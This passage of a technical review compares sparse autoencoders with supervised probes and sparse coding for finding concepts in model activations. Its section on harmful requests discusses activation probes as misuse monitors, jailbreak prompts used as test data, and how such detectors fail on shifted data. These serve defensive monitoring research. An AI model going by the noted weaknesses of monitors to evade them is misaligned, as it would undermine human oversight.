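SAEs also showed a weakness on the queries of L10H0, which carry both the recipient's name and the repeated name. Removing either name changes the log-probability difference by about 0.5, so the two matter about equally. Yet the SAEs found a latent for almost every recipient but only a few repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this "feature occlusion", in which a stronger variable hides a weaker one that also affects the output.

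More training did not solve the problem. Makelov and colleagues tried up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 sentences and 6,000 passes through the data, and varied the penalties a hundredfold. Even with a lenient $F_1$ threshold of 0.5, no SAE found latents for more than 22 repeated names. The SAEs had enough latents, since the supervised dictionary needed only about 500 vectors in total.

The supervised vectors for recipients were slightly longer than those for repeated names, which suggested that length might contribute to occlusion. To test this, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the recipient's vector from every activation and trained new SAEs. As the fraction rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer recipients and more repeated names. This is good evidence that vector length contributes to occlusion, and it would have been hard to obtain without labels.

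A short calculation shows how a small difference in length can matter. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $m$ and one latent has exactly the right direction. The latent's value $f$ minimizes $(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$, so $f = m - \lambda/2$, provided this is positive. Compared with leaving the concept out, the latent lowers the loss by

$$m^2 - \left(\lambda m - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

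For $\lambda = 1.6$, a vector of length 1.2 lowers the loss by 0.16, four times as much as a vector of length 1, which lowers it by 0.04. This only partly explains occlusion, because the weaker latent still lowers the loss. But hundreds of name vectors must overlap in 64 dimensions, and that overlap may remove the weaker latent's small benefit.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with random vectors whose average lengths matched those in L10H0. With the random vectors, the effect was clear when they required an $F_1$ of at least 0.9, but it weakened and then disappeared as they lowered the threshold. In GPT-2 Small, the effect was strong even at 0.5, so something besides vector length probably contributes.

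### Over-splitting

The position has only two values, so one or two latents should be enough to represent it. In the queries of L10H0, the task SAEs instead divided it among ten or more. Each latent was active for a small set of sentences with the same position, and these sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues call this "feature over-splitting".

Splitting a variable across several latents makes it hard to recognize. Suppose ten latents each respond to a different tenth of the sentences in which the recipient comes first, and to no others. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.18. An automatic search would reject all ten, although together they identify the position without error. Editing is affected less, because only one of the ten is active in any sentence and the algorithm can pick that one. This may be why the task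 SAEs could edit the position fairly well.

Over-splitting was at least partly systematic. When Makelov and colleagues changed the random starting values or the training sentences, the position latents were more similar across runs than chance would predict. They also showed that the SAE's objective can favour splitting even with unlimited data. They generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\mu$ of length 2. The natural description has two latents, one for each cloud, but an SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random latents had a lower loss at every penalty strength they tried.

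The lengths help to explain this result, since the centre of a cloud has a squared length of 4 and the scatter around it has an average squared length of 100. Two latents that point at the centres leave almost all of the scatter unexplained, so further latents can lower the loss by reconstructing parts of it. Each further latent responds to points from one cloud that lie in a similar direction, much as each position latent responded to an arbitrary-looking set of sentences.

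Makelov and colleagues caution that splitting need not be a failure, because a two-valued variable may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. Supervised searches avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the number of directions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) describes such a search for the position in the same model, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a direction such that copying activity along it from one sentence into another changes the output as changing the variable should. The search used one direction because the position has two values, so it could not have revealed splitting if the model used several.

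### Later designs and evaluations

These results come from one small model, one task and an early SAE design, and SAE designs and evaluations have since changed. Designs that keep only the $k$ largest latents have no penalty on latent values, which removes one source of occlusion. In the calculation above, a latent then lowers the loss by $m^2$, so strong concepts still have an advantage, but vectors of length 1.2 and 1 differ by a factor of 1.44 rather than 4. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This should discourage over-splitting in the smallest dictionary, which has too few latents to use ten on one variable, but the larger dictionaries can still over-split.

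Evaluations also became broader. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) object that most earlier work measured progress by proxies whose practical relevance is unclear. Sparsity is one such proxy. In an extreme case, a dictionary for Makelov and colleagues' task could have one latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and position. It would score very well on sparsity because each sentence would need only one active latent, but changing any variable would mean replacing the entire description. *SAEBench* uses eight evaluations, and its public collection covers more than 200 SAEs that differ in sparsity, size, design and training time.

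Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) tested control again in *MIB*, a benchmark of four tasks and five models. One part of it tests whether a method can locate a known variable in a model's activations. DAS did best, as expected, because it trains on the variable that the benchmark tests. SAE latents did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. This is stronger evidence against SAEs, because neither the latents nor the entries are trained on that variable. It also shows that the weak control in GPT-2 Small was not specific to one task.

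*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a community competition held later that year on the same benchmark, in which methods that included nonlinear functions in training located variables substantially better. TDR, linear probes and the dictionaries of Makelov and colleagues all assume that a variable corresponds to fixed directions whose effects add up. The results suggest that this assumption limits how well linear methods can do, whether or not they use labels.

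## Detecting concepts that already have labels

Makelov and colleagues tried to edit concepts. Detecting a concept is easier, because a classifier only has to predict whether the concept is present and can use any evidence in the activations. Researchers can also test detection on a much larger scale, since many datasets already have labels.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels range from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and SAEs that Google had already trained on it.

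### Building a probe from latents

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the model on each text and kept the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The SAEs turned these activations into between 16,000 and a million latents. With at most 1,024 training texts per dataset, they first narrowed the latents down by computing

$$d_j = \left|\,\overline{f_j}^{\,+} - \overline{f_j}^{\,-}\right|$$

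where the bars denote the average value of latent $j$ over the positive and the negative training texts. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest $d_j$ and trained a logistic regression on them.

The SAE was trained without labels, but this probe uses labels both to choose the latents and to weight them. The experiment therefore compares two supervised classifiers that use different coordinates. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them should need fewer examples and fit fewer accidental patterns.

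Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Ties matter for latents, which are usually zero. If a latent is active on a fraction $r$ of the positive texts and on no negative ones, its AUC is

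$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

A latent that is never wrong when active, but misses half of the positive texts, scores only 0.75.

### Comparing toolkits

Across 113 datasets, SAE probes are bound to win sometimes. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one with the best validation AUC, and applies it to test data. They ran the simulation with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. SAE probes are useful by this standard only if adding them raises the test score.

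Choosing the SAE probe on validation data, rather than by its test score, avoids overstating its advantage over the baseline. Suppose ten SAE probes and a baseline are equally good, and each measured AUC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The SAE probe with the best test score will beat the baseline by about 0.015 on average, just by luck.

With plenty of balanced training data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in this setting and hoped for more under difficult conditions.

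| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive texts | Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered test texts | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

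When the labels were noisy or the data had shifted, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

These conditions don't include the most extreme shortages. Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may have three positive examples and thousands of negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positives. Keeping all the negatives, instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05. A low score with few positives may therefore be partly due to how researchers chose the negatives.

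### A latent for "living room" that fails in French

The poor results on shifted data were the most surprising, because latents were expected to help mainly by generalizing better. In one dataset, the label indicates whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the test texts were translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

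All the English texts fit both "living rooms" and "the English phrase for living rooms" as descriptions of this latent. Its natural-language description mentioned only living rooms.

Irrelevant latents were a smaller problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the top eight latents for three datasets by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one dataset and 0.052 in another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

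One result that initially seemed to favour latents came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On these sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. Because each label is yes or no, a classifier can only be right about a mislabelled sentence by contradicting its label, so any classifier that follows the labels less closely has an advantage on those sentences.

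### How a stronger baseline changes the verdict

An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's maximum over all tokens, so a concept could count wherever it appeared in the text. Its baseline used the maximum of each raw activation entry, which Kantamneni and colleagues object is a weak comparison. An active latent may mean that a concept is present, but a single raw entry mixes many concepts, so its maximum has no clear meaning.

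They built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read:

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ reads out the concept from the token's activation vector.

SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. The SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could use the maximum over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last one. Adding the new baseline reduced this to 8.7%, so the advantage in the second comparison came largely from reading more of the text. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline.

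This standard suits someone who needs a detector and can use any method. It is less informative about whether latents match the model's own concepts, since even a perfect dictionary might improve detection only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) addresses this with artificial activations whose true features are known. Supervised probes reached an average $F_1$ of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. A dictionary that recovered the features exactly would have scored 1, so in this setting the shortfall comes from the SAEs and not from bad labels.

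### Three readouts

"The SAE did worse than a probe" can mean two different things, depending on how much of the dictionary the comparison uses. With $x$ for the activations and $f$ for the latents, the three readouts are:

- **Raw probe:** $w\cdot x + b$, trained on the activations themselves.
- **All-latent probe:** $v\cdot f + c$, with a trained weight for every latent.
- **Best single latent:** $f_j$ compared with a threshold, for whichever $j$ scores highest.

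The probes of Kantamneni and colleagues, with 16 or 128 latents, lie between a single latent and the full dictionary.

An all-latent probe should do nearly as well as a raw probe if the SAE rebuilds the activations accurately. Applying the raw probe's weights to the reconstruction $\hat x = W_d f + b_d$ gives

$$w\cdot\hat x + b = (W_d^\top w)\cdot f + (w\cdot b_d + b)$$

which is itself an all-latent probe. Nothing comparable holds for a single latent, because the concept's direction $w$ need not be close to any one direction in the dictionary.

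In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured all three readouts in a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its first part, the trunk, processes the amino acid sequence, and a diffusion module then generates the atom positions. Some parts of a protein chain coil into helices, and others form flatter strands. Jedryszek and colleagues tried to detect which amino acids belong to each kind of structure, using the trunk's activations and an SAE with 2,048 latents.

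| Readout | Helix ($F_1$) | Strand ($F_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Best single latent | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The all-latent probe kept about 97% of the raw probe's performance in the trunk. The dictionary therefore still contains most of the information about strands, but no single latent captures it well. Over-splitting, as in the position latents of GPT-2 Small, could produce this pattern.

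The comparison even favours the single latent, because Jedryszek and colleagues picked it from 2,048 candidates using the same data they scored it on, whereas they scored the probe on held-out proteins. In the diffusion module, the all-latent probe kept only about 82% of the raw performance, so the SAE seems to have lost information as well as spreading it across latents.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a model that predicts the direction a neutrino came from using flashes of light recorded by a detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarizes each event in 256 numbers. A linear probe on this summary distinguished the quarter of events with the largest prediction errors from the quarter with the smallest with an AUC of 0.925, compared with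 0.787 for a classifier using five simple measurements, such as total light.

None of the SAE's 1,024 latents passed the tests for predicting this error. A latent had to predict the error on new events, and still do so when the compared events were similar in brightness and four other respects. This test was stricter than the probe's, whose score of 0.925 only measures performance on new events. The SAE's reconstruction kept 99.4% of the variance in the summary, so the information is more likely spread over many latents than missing.

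Keeping the 20% of events that a linear probe rated most reliable reduced the median error from 51.3 to 3.4 degrees. The clearest latent in the dictionary, which responds to bright events with little noise, could not rank events this way because it is active in only about 14% of them and the rest tie at zero.

### Harmful requests

AI companies have a practical reason to compare these methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals for misuse detectors that need little compute because they reuse a model's activations instead of running a second language model over its output.

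In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting requests for harmful help in a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts from different sources. Some harmful prompts came with "jailbreaks", added text meant to get around the model's refusals. The test set included jailbreaks absent from training and harmless prompts designed to look harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

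A linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the shifted set, whereas Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

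They also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. Compared with probes on raw activations, these lost only about 0.002 in AUC on new prompts of the same kind as the training set, but 0.048 on the shifted set, or 0.039 when the SAEs were trained further on chats. So a dictionary can preserve enough information to detect a concept in familiar data and still lose some of what makes the detector robust, and the ordinary test would miss most of this loss. A more careful search for the latent values, as in classical sparse coding, might recover part of what is lost.

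The SAE did help prepare the experiment. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They still decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

A month later, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI reached a more favourable result in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Probes trained on each latent's maximum activation over all tokens did better than probes trained on raw activations at the last token. For harassment, ten latents were enough for a competitive score when training data were plentiful.

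Their raw probes did not include one that learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline removed much of the SAE advantage. The SAE probes also generalized worse than raw probes in two of four tests on shifted data, and they did poorly when trained on English and tested on other languages, much like the "living room" latent. The two laboratories' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Developers have kept using latents for this purpose. For example, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, built a rule-based classifier for toxic text in several languages from selected latents.

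### What a detection score leaves out

AUC measures how well a detector ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold. If every score in a new dataset rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the old threshold flags too many examples. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when moved from a model to its successors, but thresholds did not transfer between datasets. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

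The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the concept is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags every harmful request but also 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC is at least 0.99, yet it flags about ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

The score also depends on the labels. Jedryszek and colleagues scored probes on the same Boltz-1 activations against a database that records only experimentally confirmed structures, and the $F_1$ for helices fell from 0.85 to 0.41. About 90% of the apparent false alarms were helices that nobody had annotated. Labels can also inflate a detector's score if they happen to coincide with something simpler, like the question marks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts and reported that using SAE latents does not prevent such shortcuts.

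Finally, a direction that detects a concept may have little effect on the output, like Langdon and Engel's decoder axis. When Jedryszek and colleagues added the helix probe's direction to the trunk's output, the share of helix in the predicted proteins rose by 3.9 percentage points. Adding the strand direction had no such effect, even though it detected strands in the same proteins with an $F_1$ of 0.78. Noise cancellation in the probe's weights probably doesn't fully explain this, because the direction of the best strand latent failed too. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that the model builds strands from a separate representation of pairs of amino acids, which they did not edit.

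Whether a model uses a latent can also depend on the output examined. In PolarBERT, removing the latent for bright, low-noise events changed the error of the predicted direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the error. Removing the same latent raised this predicted error by roughly a third.

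## More concepts than dimensions: where both methods fail

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had little advantage over probes on raw activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition causes problems for both, and that sparse coding, an older method, could do better. They tested this in simulations where they knew which concepts had produced each activation vector.

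### Linear encoding and linear recovery

Let $z$ hold the values of $n$ concepts in one text, most of them zero. A layer with $m$ dimensions encodes the concepts linearly if its activations are

$$x = Az = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$. Whether a linear probe can read a concept back out is a separate question, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, emphasize. A probe with weights $b_i$ returns

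$$b_i\cdot x = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

Recovering $z_i$ requires $b_i\cdot a_i$ to be close to 1 and the sum, which is the interference from the other active concepts, to be close to 0.

Concept directions may overlap. If two concepts have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a probe with weights $(1, -0.75)$ reads the first concept exactly, because the probe is perpendicular to the second concept's direction. The directions are encoding weights and the probe's weights are decoding weights. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be almost perpendicular for the same concept, so an SAE's encoder and decoder weights can differ without either being wrong.

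In two dimensions, a probe can't be perpendicular to two concepts that point in different directions. If there are three such concepts, a probe for one will also pick up at least one of the others.

### A probe that fails on a new combination

Barin-Pacela and colleagues work through a case with three concepts in two dimensions. At most two concepts are active at once, with values between 0 and 1. In a version with simple numbers, the directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so

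$$x = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3)$$

The probe must classify whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. In the training data, concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together.

A probe that reads the first coordinate classifies every training example correctly. It returns $z_1$ for the first pair and $-z_3$, which is never above 0.5, for the second. But when concepts 1 and 3 appear together, it returns $z_1 - z_3$. If both are 0.8, it returns 0 and misses concept 1. With values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the probe is correct on 62.5% of these new examples, compared with 50% for always answering "no".

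The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, one for each pair of concepts. In the wedge between concepts 1 and 2, the points with $z_1 = 0.5$ form a vertical line starting at $(0.5, 0)$. In the wedge between concepts 1 and 3, they form a diagonal line that starts at the same point and runs down to the left. The true boundary therefore bends, and the training data contained only the vertical part. Training on all three pairs would not fix the probe's errors, because no straight line follows both parts.

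The activations still determine all three values if the values are non-negative and at most two concepts are active. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every concept's value leaves $x$ unchanged. The activations $(0, -0.8)$ could therefore come from the values $(0.8, 0, 0.8)$ or $(0.9, 0.1, 0.9)$, but only the first has at most two active concepts. It also has the smallest sum of any non-negative solution, so a decoder that minimizes the sum over non-negative solutions recovers the correct values, even if concepts 1 and 3 have never appeared together before.

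### How many dimensions a decoder needs

Suppose that up to $k$ of the $n$ concepts are active at once. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs. Garg and colleagues derived the corresponding lower bound for linear decoders. Up to constant factors, the two are

$$m_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx k\ln\frac{n}{k}, \qquad m_{\text{linear}} \gtrsim \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

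They also show that about $k^2\ln n$ dimensions are enough for linear decoding, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

The square comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all $k$ active concepts has the same sign. To keep the total error below $\epsilon$, each concept may contribute only about $\epsilon/k$. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt m$, so $m$ has to grow with $k^2/\epsilon^2$.

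Setting the unknown constants to 1, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering a million concepts with 100 active at once takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. By these estimates, a language model layer with 4,096 dimensions has enough for nonlinear recovery but too few for linear recovery. In their simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was closer to 2, which raises that estimate to about 1,840 dimensions, still below 4,096. The constant for linear recovery depends on the error one accepts, so 20,000 is only a rough guide.

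The linear bound also requires every concept to be readable in every possible combination, but a single probe can do well without that. Suppose the 4,096-dimensional layer represents concepts as random directions and each active concept has the value 1. The interference from 100 active concepts then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 gives a false positive on about 0.07% of texts without the concept. On a balanced test set, it would look almost perfect. But a million such probes would give about 700 false positives per text, when only 100 concepts are present. Individual probes can therefore score highly even if linear decoding fails as a full readout of the layer.

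Garg and colleagues prove that, for concepts that are either present or absent, the bound still holds when the linear readout is followed by a bias and a ReLU. A standard SAE's encoder computes each latent this way, so it has the same quadratic limit. The proof assumes a fixed threshold for each concept, so it doesn't cover top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest latents and therefore have a cutoff that depends on the other latents.

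### When sparse codes are recoverable

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines several theories to explain when one can recover a network's concepts from its activations.

The first condition is that the network encodes the concepts linearly. A theorem shows that networks trained to classify do this under certain assumptions, if training reaches the best possible solution. But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as concepts, so it doesn't cover networks with more concepts than dimensions, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. Linear encoding is also an incomplete account. If a network simply added up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square would produce the same activations as a red triangle with a blue square.

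The second condition is that few enough concepts are active at once and no two sparse combinations of them produce nearly the same activations. Random directions satisfy this with high probability once $m$ is large enough compared with $k\ln(n/k)$.

Compressed sensing also assumes that the decoder knows the matrix $A$. For a language model, $A$ is unknown, so the method has to learn a dictionary from the activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives testable theoretical conditions for this. It considers data with a rich enough variety of concept combinations, and dictionaries for which no alternative is both smaller and uses fewer active concepts. Any such dictionary is either the true one or needs at least twice as many active concepts as the true one for some input. This result distinguishes the true dictionary from the alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee that training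 will find it.

Labels would help with this step. A researcher with labels for all the concepts could recover the columns of $A$ by regressing the activations on them, as TDR does, and then use sparse coding to read new combinations. Labels for one concept are not enough. In the three-concept example, with the two training pairs equally common, regressing on $z_1$ alone gives the direction $(1.6, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. This error is omitted-variable bias, which arises because concept 3 is always absent when concept 1 is present.

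Without labels, researchers can't directly check the recovered concepts. Klindt and colleagues propose testing how well people can interpret them, for example by asking someone to spot an unrelated word mixed in with words that activate a latent. The test assumes that true concepts are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

### Sparse coding one input at a time

With a fixed dictionary $W$, sparse coding solves a separate problem for every activation vector:

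$$\min_f\; \tfrac12\lVert x - Wf\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j |f_j|$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with all latents at zero. It then adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them toward zero, repeating these two steps a hundred times or more. Once one latent accounts for part of the activations, overlapping latents have less error left to reduce and can return to zero. A standard SAE encoder can't make such corrections because it computes all its latents in a single pass.

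The method also learns the dictionary by alternating between finding the latents for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary for those latents.

In the main simulations, 10 concepts were active at once, and the label was again whether concept 1 exceeded 0.5. During training, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test, it appeared only with concepts from the second half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier predicted the label in these new combinations. They also computed a recovery score, the average correlation between each true concept and the latent matched to it.

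With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. Its recovery score was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones. The activations therefore contained the necessary information throughout.

Accuracy was 92% with a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

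More training data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000 raised sparse coding's recovery score from about 0.5 to 0.98. Its accuracy on new combinations reached 88%, compared with 68% for the probe. Top-k and ReLU SAEs levelled off at recovery scores of 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

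With 10,000 concepts, the learned dictionary failed too. Its recovery score dropped to about 0.3, and its accuracy fell below the probe's. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. But a shortage of data could explain much of this result. They used 5,000 training examples at every size, so with 10,000 concepts, each concept was active in only about five examples on average. In the experiment with 100 concepts, the recovery score was just 0.5 when each concept appeared ten times.

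### The dictionary or the encoder

An SAE could fail because its dictionary points in the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. The recovery score generally stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where learning worked.

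A badly chosen penalty did not explain the failure either. With 5,000 concepts, the best $\lambda$ raised the score on some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, but a score of about 0.95 was possible with the true dictionary. The error was in the orientation of the learned directions. Their lengths were nearly right, and correcting the small remaining differences changed nothing.

The encoders were also poor. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which about one was correct. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the dictionary, because even a perfect encoder would have to use its wrong directions. The results suggest that searching more carefully for latent values would not, alone, fix existing SAEs.

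Top-k SAEs are an exception, at least with 100 concepts. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary achieved a recovery score of 0.87 on new combinations. Only about half of the latents that the SAE's encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to be weaker than the dictionary here. The paper is inconsistent about larger sizes. According to its main discussion, the advantage disappears, but a figure caption gives a cosine above 0.9 at every size.

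A better encoder isn't enough to handle new combinations either. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the SAE encoder in the three-concept case, it recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but still assigned examples of the new pair to pairs from the training data. The encoder had learned which concepts occur together as well as how to separate them.

### A more favourable test for SAEs

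Unsupervised SAEs did better in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), which shows that two networks can encode the same concepts and still look very different. If both networks encode the same $n$ concepts in $m$ neurons using independent random directions, two standard similarity scores fall to about $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 concepts in 100 neurons, the scores would be about 0.1. Two networks that share only some concepts can even score higher than two that share all of them, if the first pair has more neurons.

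To see whether sparse codes fix this, Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 concepts with 32 or 64 active at once. To set an upper limit, they trained top-k networks on the true concept values to both compress and recover the concepts. Similarity scores from the recovered concepts stayed near 1 when $m$ was above $k\ln(n/k)$, which is about 111 dimensions for 32 active concepts. An unsupervised top-k SAE, trained only on activations, scored well above the raw activations and came close to the upper limit in this range.

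This test was easier than the one by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in several ways. With 8,192 training examples and 32 active concepts, each concept appeared about 256 times. The SAE had the correct numbers of total and active latents, and the study did not hold out combinations. The score came from a linear regression on the latents. A regression can undo linear mixing, so a high score doesn't require each latent to match one concept.

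Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two families of trained vision models, DINO and CLIP. For most of the 630 pairs of layers, one layer's SAE latents predicted the other layer's activations better than its raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks, because they trained the SAEs to reconstruct the activations of both layers, and the latents gave the regression twice as many predictors as the raw activations did.

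### Do the results carry over to language models?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on eight text classification datasets, using activations from two small language models. They trained a logistic classifier on sparse coding latents, SAE latents, or the raw activations. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out texts.

| Model | Dictionary size | Sparse coding, learned dictionary | SAE | Raw activations |
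|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the top-k SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw probe on six. This is decent evidence that SAEs lose something that another unsupervised method can keep. The advantage over raw probes is much less convincing, because it is only about two texts per thousand on both models, and the reported errors reflect variation between three training runs, not the choice of test texts. The training setup for Pythia-70M also lists only 50,000 tokens, very few for learning a dictionary.

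These results only partly answer the case for probes. They support the finding that SAE latents don't improve on raw activations, and the simulations suggest a plausible reason, which is that the SAEs learned poor dictionaries. They also show that an SAE's failure isn't evidence that sparse codes are useless. But the language-model experiment drew its training and test texts from the same distribution, so it didn't test the theory's prediction of failure on new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

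The shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues come fairly close. The French texts about living rooms, for example, combine a familiar concept with an unfamiliar language. Running sparse coding on those datasets would show whether its small advantage grows when the combinations are new, as it did in the simulations.

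## Random labels and random networks as controls

In a simulation, researchers can compare the concepts a method finds with the ones they put in. In a real network they don't know the right answer, so they often run the method where there should be nothing to find. If a probe does equally well on meaningless labels, or an SAE finds equally readable latents in an untrained network, the original result is weak evidence.

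### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe chose the correct one of 45 tags for 97.2% of words. ELMo's activations may encode the part of speech, but the probe may also have recognized each word and learned its usual tag from the roughly 40,000 training sentences.

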